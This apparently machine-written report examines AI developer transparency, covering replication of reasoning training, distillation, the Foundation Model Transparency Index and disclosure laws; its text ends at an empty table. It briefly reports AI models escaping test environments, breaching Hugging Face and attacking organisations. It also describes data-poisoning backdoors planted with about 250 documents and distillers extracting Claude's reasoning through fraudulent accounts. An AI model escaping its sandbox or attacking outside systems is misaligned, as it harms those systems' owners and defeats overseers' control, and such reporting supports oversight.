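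advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

DeepSeek reported that this kind of training brought Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to 47% on AIME'24. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained the same model with plain GRPO and got 30%. After several changes they reached 50%. The biggest gain, 8 points, came from skipping problems that the model always solved or always failed. Every answer to such a problem earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The team published its code and about 17,000 training problems.

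*DAPO* replicated the finding that reinforcement learning can produce strong reasoning, and others can now reproduce its result. But DeepSeek may have solved the same difficulties in other ways or had better training problems, and outsiders can't tell which from a similar score.

Hugging Face's Open R1 project began with distillation. DeepSeek had trained small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them solutions written by R1, and kept the examples private. Open R1 used R1's public weights to generate new solutions and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 350,000 of them. The new model scored 52.7% on AIME'24 and 89.0% on MATH500, while DeepSeek's model of the same size scored 51.3% and 93.5%. Outsiders could therefore mostly replace the missing data for this purpose. However, the experiment relied on R1, so it couldn't test how DeepSeek had made R1.

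The models that most groups started from posed a harder problem. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, which should have taught it nothing. Its score on MATH500 still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Llama and Olmo models showed no comparable gain. Shao and colleagues suggest that the training encouraged Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in computer code. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose another explanation, that Qwen had seen the test in training. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 question, the same Qwen model could complete the rest word for word in more than half of cases.

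Both explanations could be partly right, but outsiders can't settle the matter because Alibaba hasn't released the training data. Ettinger and colleagues built a version of Olmo 3 for this kind of research. They started reinforcement learning from a base model whose training data is public, and removed overlap between the new problems and the earlier training text. Researchers who find a gain on that model have far fewer doubts about its cause than they would with Qwen.

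DeepSeek later disclosed in a peer-reviewed version of its paper in *Nature* that the training that turned its base model into R1 had cost about $294,000. Since the base model's weights were public, money was a smaller obstacle than the missing data, at least for a well-funded laboratory. DeepSeek also acknowledged that the base model's web data contained text generated by OpenAI's models. How much this text contributed to R1's reasoning is still unknown.

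### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The gap in hacking ability is wider, at six to seven months, according to an October entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These figures compare released models, so they exclude models that companies use only internally.

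Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Meta's Muse Spark Open roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open-weight models in October. This progress doesn't help someone who needs the training data.

Fully open models lag further. Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size, because it performs about as well as GPT-OSS, a set of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Snowball's average rank across Marin's tests was slightly better, 8.13 against 8.93, but a gap of less than 4.14 could be due to chance. Snowball is probably further behind the best open-weight models, which are much larger. Adding four months for the gap between open-weight and closed models puts Snowball at least a year behind the commercial leaders, though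 the two estimates use different tests. Marin 535B might reduce this lag, but it has only just finished pre-training.

### Do findings carry over to larger models?

Grok 4's training took about 80 times as much compute as Apertus 70B's. Some results can be extrapolated reliably across gaps of this size. For the Delphi models, Marin's team fitted a trend to small runs and predicted the final loss of a run with 300 times as much compute. They published the prediction in advance, and it was within 0.2% of the result, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*. Marin's next two large runs came within 1% of their targets. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes the start of the 535B run as "almost boringly" close to predictions.

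Test scores can be predictable too. Ai2 fitted a line to the four smaller Olmicro models and predicted the largest one's average score to within 0.3 points. But all these forecasts are for models in one family, trained with one recipe. Forecasting for a company's model with different data and a different design would require a trend fitted to that company's own small models, which outsiders don't have.

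Comparisons between recipes are less dependable. Magnusson and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets for *DataDecide*. When they compared two datasets, the one that produced the better model at 150 million weights also did so at a billion weights about 80% of the time.

Trends can also reverse. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, looked at eleven tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. When they tested a model trained with five times more compute than any tested before, performance improved again on six of the tasks. An outsider with access only to the smaller models would have predicted further decline.

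In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included malicious documents. They found that about 250 of these documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger at every size. Perhaps surprisingly, this was true even for the largest models, which were trained on over 20 times more clean text. The result gives companies a good reason to check their own data, but it doesn't prove that the attack would work on a model a hundred times larger with extensive post-training.

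Findings from open models probably carry over to commercial ones least well when they concern post-training. Feuer notes that very little good data for reinforcement learning is public, while commercial laboratories buy or build their own. A study of how Olmo memorises text is likely to apply in outline to a commercial model, because both learn from web text in much the same way, but a study of how Olmo behaves as an agent may not, because the commercial model was trained on tasks that nobody outside the company has seen. Researchers can use open models to find out what to look for, and then test the commercial product directly.

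### Should developers release everything?

Open Athena argues that scientists can't fully understand advanced AI unless they can build and study it at a scale near the frontier. The dispute over Qwen supports this, because researchers might experiment on the weights for years without settling a question they could answer in an afternoon by searching the training data.

The objection to fully open releases is that they can't be withdrawn if they turn out to be dangerous. They usually include the base model, which hasn't been trained to refuse requests, so a malicious user has no safeguards to remove. The released code also makes it easier to continue training the model on harmful material. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed models in hacking, then by next summer criminals will be able to download models that hack roughly as well as today's closed ones.

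The danger a fully open model adds depends on what people can already download. Snowball is about as capable as open-weight models from a year earlier, so a criminal would do better with a newer open-weight model. The published recipe could help somebody train a stronger model, but a group with millions of dollars for chips could start from better weights for free. For now, the scientific gain from full release seems to outweigh the added risk, but that judgement would change if fully open models caught up with the best open-weight ones.

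Developers can reduce the risk by removing dangerous material from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering out text relevant to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered data, and they resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

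Filtering training data also conflicts with full openness. If the developer publishes the removed documents, an attacker can train the model on them to restore the missing knowledge. If the developer keeps them private, outsiders can't check whether the filter removed only what the developer says it did.

A developer could instead publish everything for its small models and withhold its largest. Olmicro's 1,707 checkpoints are enough for many studies of how models learn, and training its smallest model takes about a day on eight chips. But outsiders would still need the largest model's training data to check whether it was trained on a benchmark.

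## Why companies withhold how their models are built

A company that publishes its training methods helps people who want to check its claims, but it also helps its competitors. Suppose companies A and B each know something useful that the other doesn't. Learning the other's methods is worth $5 million to either company, because it saves experiments. Publishing costs a company $3 million, because the company gives up part of its lead. The table shows each company's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with neither publishing.

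| | B discloses | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 3, B gains 5 |
| A withholds | A gains 5, B loses 3 | No change |

If company B discloses, company A gains $5 million by withholding but only $2 million by disclosing. If B withholds, A loses $3 million by disclosing and nothing by withholding. A is better off withholding in both cases, and so is B. Both therefore withhold, and each misses the $2 million it would have gained if both had disclosed, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

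The result depends on the numbers. If the companies sell nearly the same product, each might use the other's methods to undercut its prices, and a company might lose 6 instead of 3 by publishing. Both companies would then be better off keeping their methods secret, though their customers might not be.

The table also applies only if the companies choose once. If they face the same choice every year, A can share for as long as B does and stop for good if B stops. B then chooses between a single gain of 5 and 2 a year for as long as the arrangement lasts, and sharing pays if B values next year's money at 60% or more of this year's. But B could publish a method without the one setting that makes it work, and A might need months of failed runs to notice.

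A company with a big lead has less reason to cooperate. If B's methods are worth only 1 to A, A loses 2 even when both disclose. B has less of a lead to protect, so it may lose very little by publishing.

Openness can also bring a company customers or recruits. If these benefits are worth more than 3, the company does better by disclosing, regardless of what its rival does. A law requiring both companies to disclose would also end the deadlock.

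Outsiders who want to check the companies' claims don't appear in the table. Their interest affects the outcome only if customers, investors or governments reward a company for satisfying it.

### The GPT-4 report

Before 2023, the leading companies mostly kept their weights, data and training code to themselves but described their methods in papers. They usually published the network's design and its hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. OpenAI broke with this practice in March 2023, when its *GPT-4 Technical Report* withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

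The report still contained many results, but outsiders could check only some of them. Anyone with access to GPT-4 could give it the same kinds of exam questions. OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The supporting chart gives each run's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the prediction was good but not how large any of the runs were. The company admitted that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, had got into the training data by mistake, and it dropped those results. It checked other tests for the same problem, but outsiders could not repeat those checks without the data.

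Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping details of its models secret (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He gave the same explanation to Fortune (2023). Sutskever also called training data a form of technology, which OpenAI kept secret for much the same reason as the number of weights. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

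Sutskever expected that within a few years everyone would see open-sourcing AI as unwise. That hasn't happened, and OpenAI itself has since released the GPT-OSS models. OpenAI had also promised to give more technical details to third parties, who would advise it how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. That might help the company decide what to publish, but it wouldn't let other scientists test the results.

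### Stricter rules for researchers

Other laboratories later tightened their rules on what staff may publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times interviewed seven current and former scientists and reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). A longer extract on Slashdot mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing its 2017 Transformer paper today. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a rival might well find an equivalent method before such an embargo ends.

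Selective publication is a worse problem for outsiders than delay. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models did poorly, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. If the claims are true, DeepMind's published papers make its models look better than they are. However, all three accounts depend on the same newspaper report, and most of its sources described internal decisions that outsiders can't examine.

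Meta's research division, FAIR, had long published freely. It must now put projects through stricter internal review before release, according to six people cited in The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. LeCun, the company's best-known AI scientist, reportedly considered stepping down in September 2025, though partly for other reasons.

Companies have also been slow to document finished products. Google published a six-page model card, a short description of a model and its tests, three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview. British lawmakers accused the company of breaking a promise made at an international summit, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They also complained that the card lacked substantive detail about external evaluations and that Google would not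 confirm whether government agencies had taken part in testing.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from several American universities have tried to measure these changes with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has scored AI companies since 2023 on what they disclose about their main model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into building the model, such as data, compute and cost; 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and release; and 36 concern how people use it and how the company responds to misuse.

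The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit reports about themselves. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two people then independently scored each company on each indicator, agreeing in 89% of cases and settling the rest by discussion. The companies could respond before the scores became final, and their corrections and additions raised the average by almost 10 points.

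The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025, which the researchers usually give as 40.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | 14 |
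| xAI | – | 14 |

The 17-point fall makes the industry's retreat look larger than it was, because 11 of those points come from changes in who took part. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell 6 points, from about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025. The four newcomers averaged less than 22, while the five organisations that left had averaged about 63.

Even the 6-point fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers rewrote most of the test, keeping nine indicators unchanged, adapting 36 and adding 55. Many of the requirements are stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a vague list of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to name the abilities it had specifically trained for. It also now has to publish the code and prompts to get credit for a reproducible evaluation. A few requirements became easier, such as naming the five largest data sources instead of all.

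How the researchers collected the information also affects the scores. Reports they prepared themselves scored about half as high as those companies submitted, partly because companies can reveal facts that nobody else could find. Mistral and Anthropic submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain some of Mistral's 37-point drop. The earlier rise from 37 to 58 had a similar cause, because companies could first submit reports in 2024 and revealed new information on about 17 indicators on average.

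The best evidence of a real decline comes from comparing a company's answers to the same question in both years. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and then stopped doing so. Meta lost points in all three parts of the index and published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had written a detailed one for Llama 2. These examples show that some companies became more secretive, but not how much the industry as a whole changed.

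One of the reported declines in disclosure is doubtful. In 2024 Meta said it had used 16,000 A100 chips. For Llama 4 it reported 7.38 million H100 hours but not the number of chips, which Wan and colleagues count as a partial loss of information. But chip-hours are more useful for estimating cost than a chip count without a training time. At $2 an hour, the Llama 4 figure comes to about $15 million.

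A 2026 edition does not seem to have appeared yet. The version Wan and colleagues published in a journal in 2026 is the 2025 edition, so its scores describe models that were current in the first half of 2025.

### What companies keep to themselves

Twelve of the 13 companies published results of tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM also published the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests. Only IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat its tests of risks. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. All of this information would help an outsider check a score, and most of it would be of little use to a rival trying to build a better model.

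Competition alone can't explain the secrecy. Companies use high scores to sell products and have little to gain from describing the tests in detail, which could make the scores less convincing. Wan and colleagues suggest that disclosing a model's risks could expose a company to lawsuits, and that copyright cases discourage disclosure of training data. Anthropic, for example, settled a case brought by book authors for $1.5 billion. A company facing such claims has good reason not to reveal its sources, even if competitors would learn nothing from them.

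Companies mostly cite competition. Anthropic's entry describes the information for 27 of the 100 indicators as proprietary and withheld to protect the company's competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google gave more varied reasons. It feared that details of its data would help people poison the data and that compute figures would reveal trade secrets, and it considered the total cost of a model highly confidential.

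IBM disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for hyperparameter search, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. The small share for the final run is consistent with what Denain and Wu found at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Writer, which sells models to businesses, reported a very different split, with about $6 million spent on compute and $1.5 million on R&D.

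A company that releases its model's weights may still disclose little else. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba scored poorly even though they release weights. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) distinguishes openness, which means publishing weights, from transparency about a company's practices. IBM rates high on both, while Writer scored 72 on the index with closed weights.

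### What a rival would gain

For models of GPT-3's generation, publishing every hyperparameter probably saved anyone copying the model about 8% of the compute they needed. This is a rough estimate with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%, or $68,000 to $1.6 million for GPT-3. EleutherAI based the settings for its GPT-NeoX-20B model on GPT-3's because it couldn't afford to search for its own.

GPT-3's training code might have saved more time. If OpenAI had published it, EleutherAI might have finished about two months sooner but Meta only about two weeks, because Meta had more engineers and more experience. These are guesses, but they suggest that disclosure helps small groups more than strong competitors. Small groups are also the most likely to spend time checking other people's results.

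A saving of 1% to 20% on the $225 million run discussed earlier would be between $2 million and $45 million. But modern recipes are much more complicated than GPT-3's, and the estimate covers only the settings for a model whose general design was already public. Knowing which ideas work could be worth far more. According to Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute other than final runs. A rival that avoided even a tenth of that would save $450 million.

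Secrecy protects only part of this value. Denain and Wu note that ideas also spread through rumours, and that competitors can study a model's behaviour to work out how its developer built it. Competitors can also train their own models on its outputs.

### Distillation

To distil a model, a competitor writes many prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as fixing faulty code, and collects the stronger model's answers. It can discard bad answers, for instance by running the code to check that it works. It then trains its own model to predict the remaining answers token by token. The competitor needs only access to the API, not information about how the original developer trained the model.

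AI companies routinely distill their own models, training smaller, cheaper ones on the larger models' outputs. Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to distill Claude. The company's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use, and when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

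Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account details and other technical traces, in some cases with support from other firms. It described this evidence without publishing it, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

The campaign could have been very cheap. At $21 per thousand short requests, the price of the refusal test described earlier, 13 million exchanges would cost about $273,000. Coding tasks use far more text, but even at 20 times that price they would cost about $5.5 million, or about 4% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D compute in four quarters.

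It is harder to say how much the answers improved MiniMax's models. Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' apparent progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Denain and Wu find MiniMax's relatively high spending on final runs consistent with this claim, but inconclusive. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much they helped. Open R1 trained a capable small model on 350,000 solutions, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have been valuable if it chose them well.

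### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are better material for training a competitor's smaller model than the answer alone because they show how to reach it. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the full version, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Anthropic's account of distillation came more than a year later, so the campaign it describes can't have been the original cause of OpenAI's decision.

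Competitors have tried to get around the restriction. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind them, while Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. The text they obtained may not match what Claude originally wrote, but it could still be good enough for training.

Hiding the reasoning also deprives people who test models of useful evidence. The full text may show that a model treated the task as a possible test or that a correct answer was a guess, and a summary can leave this out. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but outsiders need to see it to study how reliable it is. Wan and colleagues now include the availability of this text among their 100 indicators.

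Anthropic's other defences could also affect honest testers. The company has tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers often used these routes to open fraudulent accounts. It also looks for large numbers of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability, and a safety researcher who sends a thousand versions of a dangerous request produces much the same pattern. In the campaigns Anthropic described, the average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, so volume per account wouldn't reliably distinguish a distiller from a researcher.

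Anthropic is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. If these changes altered the answers in ways researchers didn't know about, they would add another uncertainty to any test of the model.

### Does security justify the secrecy?

Companies often cite security as a reason for withholding information they also want to keep from competitors. Asking who could do harm with the information helps separate the two motives.

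Training recipes for the largest models are of little use to a criminal who can't pay for a $225 million training run. The organisations that can afford one are mostly other AI companies and governments, so the security argument for withholding them is mainly about hostile states and companies that work with them. Anthropic makes a version of this argument when it warns that foreign laboratories could feed abilities distilled from Claude into military and surveillance systems. The concern is reasonable, but Anthropic would have a commercial motive to stop distillation even if every competitor were harmless.

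Google told Wan and colleagues that exact figures for compute and model size could help "bad actors" work out its approach. This argument seems weak for the compute figure alone, because a number such as 10²⁶ FLOP measures how much computation a run used but gives almost no information about how to repeat it. Epoch AI also already publishes compute estimates for many models.

Google's worry about poisoned data is more convincing. An attacker who knew which obscure websites a company collected could place malicious documents there, and Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 to plant a hidden trigger in a model. But this is a reason to withhold a detailed list of sources, not the dataset's size or mix of languages. Eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed neither.

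The companies' disclosures also suggest that security is not their main reason for withholding information. Eight of them, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their weights from theft, which one might expect to be among the most sensitive subjects. Wan and colleagues ask only for a general description, so the answers probably gave thieves little help. The companies could describe many other things in equally general terms.

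The security argument for secrecy is strongest for weights. Anyone who obtains a dangerous model's weights can use it without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. Anthropic says that models distilled from Claude are also unlikely to keep its safeguards, which is plausible if the distiller collects only useful answers and not refusals. A company can therefore have good security reasons to keep a powerful model's weights private and still publish its test prompts, a summary of its data and the cost of training. If even a summary would be risky, the company could show the details to an auditor in confidence.

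When Sutskever judged in 2023 that competition was a more important reason than safety for withholding how models are built, models were much weaker. The security case for withholding weights has grown since then, as he predicted. The security case for withholding information about the overlap between a model's training data and its benchmarks has not grown in the same way.

### Reasons to publish

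Some companies find that openness helps them recruit researchers, who build their reputations on published work. Publishing details also makes a company's results more believable to the experts it wants to hire. The disputes over publication rules at Google DeepMind and Meta suggest that many scientists still care about being able to publish, although they may accept more secrecy in return for high salaries and large amounts of compute.

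Customers can reward openness too. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the legal risk, so it has reason to ask about the training data. IBM advertises its Granite models partly by contrasting them with models trained on pirated data. IBM also loses less by disclosing than OpenAI would, because few competitors want to copy an 8-billion-weight model. Business customers don't force every supplier to be open, since Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

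A company may also give away one product to sell another. Nvidia published the code for its Megatron language model, which helps people train models on Nvidia's chips. It did not publish the weights, which would have let some of those people skip training.

Chinese developers have several reasons to publish weights. Most are behind the American leaders, so they give up less of an advantage and may gain a lot of attention. Foreign customers who don't want to send their data to a Chinese server can run the model on their own machines. Other companies can also host it, which helps a developer that is short of chips. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it can earn money when people use its free models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that secrecy offers only a temporary advantage in a fast-moving field, and that openness helps attract talented people.

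Companies have much less reason to publish training data and code than model weights. Customers can use a model without the data and code, while competitors could learn from them and copyright owners could search the data for their work. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their weights but keep most of their training data and code private, which gives them much of the commercial benefit of openness but leaves outsiders unable to check how they made their models.

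## What the law makes companies disclose

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to disclose information they would otherwise keep private. Under most of these laws, the public gets summaries, and officials can get more detail if they promise to keep it confidential.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. American and EU law use nearly the same definition. The owner doesn't have to register the secret, and protection lasts as long as the secrecy does. The law forbids only improper ways of obtaining it, such as theft or breaking a confidentiality agreement. A competitor that discovers a company's secret learning rate through its own experiments may use it.

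Not everything a company keeps private meets this definition. The settings for a 10²⁶-operation training run probably do, since a rival would save money by knowing them. A bad result on a safety test may embarrass the company, but a rival probably could not use it to build a better model.

In the United States, trade secrets are a form of property, and the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property without compensation. The Supreme Court applied this to pesticide data in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). It held that the government owed compensation if it published data after promising confidentiality, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing that the agency might publish it. Massachusetts later required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, which the state could publish. A federal appeals court struck down that law in 2002 as an uncompensated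 taking.

Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring only general descriptions, letting companies black out sensitive passages, or having them send the details to an agency that must protect them. The AI laws use all three methods.

### The EU's documentation rules

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to keep technical documentation on its design, number of weights, training data, compute, energy use and test results. The company must give this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, on request. Businesses that build products on the model get a shorter version, which may leave out trade secrets, but outside researchers have no right to see either version.

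The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what companies must tell the public about their training content. A company must name the large public datasets it used and say whether it also used licensed data, users' data or text generated by other models. For pages it collected from the web itself, it must list the domains that supplied the most content, up to the top 10%. A large newspaper can therefore find out that its site was used, but not which articles, and the owner of a small blog probably won't be able to tell whether the blog was used at all.

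The template asks for the amount of training text only in broad ranges, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Olmo 3 32B, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, falls in the same range as a model trained on 1.1 billion. The Commission uses these ranges to protect trade secrets, because the Act calls for a summary that is broad in scope rather than technically detailed. Even so, the template requires more than most companies in the 2025 Transparency Index had disclosed about the size of their data.

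Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide the technical documentation, but they must still publish the summary. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies with such models must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 is far above this threshold and DeepSeek-R1 is below it.

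Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Grok 4 came out a few weeks before the 2025 date and GPT-5 a few days after it, so of the two, only GPT-5 needed a summary from the start.

### The Commission's power to inspect

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the company complies when its documents are not enough to show this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand the weights, the source code, access to the servers that run the model, and the ability to change the model's internal state during a test. It can ask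 for as much access as the company's own employees have, and it can make the company switch off logging so that its staff cannot watch what the evaluators do.

The regulation's list of examples does not include training data. Employee-level access could include the data, since some employees work with it, but a company might argue that searching the data is not part of evaluating a model.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. To judge their independence, it looks at their contracts with any AI company over at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the most experienced evaluators, because they gained much of their experience working with these companies. The experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain adequate security, and the company can object to a particular expert if it gives reasons.

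If the Commission issues preliminary findings, the company can see the evidence and has at least 21 days to respond. If the evidence includes a competitor's secrets, the Commission can show the full documents to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who may not share the contents with the company that hired them. Competition authorities have long used similar arrangements.

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include supplying misleading information and refusing access to the model. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, the maximum depends heavily on which year's turnover is used. On its projected 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion, the maximum would be about $135 million. If the calculation used 2026, the third quarter alone would add $509 million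 to the maximum.

The first test of these powers concerns security incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face. Anthropic has said that Claude reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. It was still studying their replies on 6 December and could open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

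The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the companies' defence succeeds, the Commission will have strong powers over models on sale but much weaker ones over models still in testing.

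### Safety reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. With each new model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of the risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part.

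Some information goes only to the state. Developers have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or a loss of control that causes injury. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request.

A company may black out trade secrets in the published documents, as well as anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, but it doesn't have to send that version to the state. An official who suspects a company has removed too much would therefore have to start an investigation to find out.

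California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter. The fine may matter less than the publicity, particularly for a company that markets itself as careful.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and the legislature did so in 2026. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts the legislature originally passed.

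The federal government could still override both laws. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### California's training-data law and xAI

Another California law, AB 2013, covers generative AI systems of any size that are available to the state's residents. Since January 2026, developers of these systems have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists what the summary must include: where the data came from, when it was collected, whether any was bought or licensed, and whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic text. Developers must also give the number of data points, but they can give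 it as a range. The law has no express exception for trade secrets. It also sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair business practices to enforce it.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that training datasets are valuable precisely because they are not public, as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. Besides the Fifth Amendment, the company relied on its right to free speech, which can include a right not to speak, and on the Fourteenth Amendment. Jacqui Irwin, who wrote the law, had said that it would help consumers compare competing systems.

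In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. He accepted that xAI had a real reason to fear enforcement. But to win on the Fifth Amendment, the company had to show that the information it would have to publish was a trade secret, and PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he found this claim too abstract. Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* notes that he did not rule on whether the law is constitutional.

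xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by a group that supports the law, expected an opinion before the end of the year. CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. That isn't decisive, because a collection of public documents can be a trade secret if the selection is valuable and unknown. xAI's bigger difficulty is that the law asks only for a summary. Hattingh, in a commentary on the case, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have already published theirs, and both have as much to lose from copying as xAI does.

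The table sets the rules side by side.

| Law | What the public gets | What officials get | What a company may hold back from the public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
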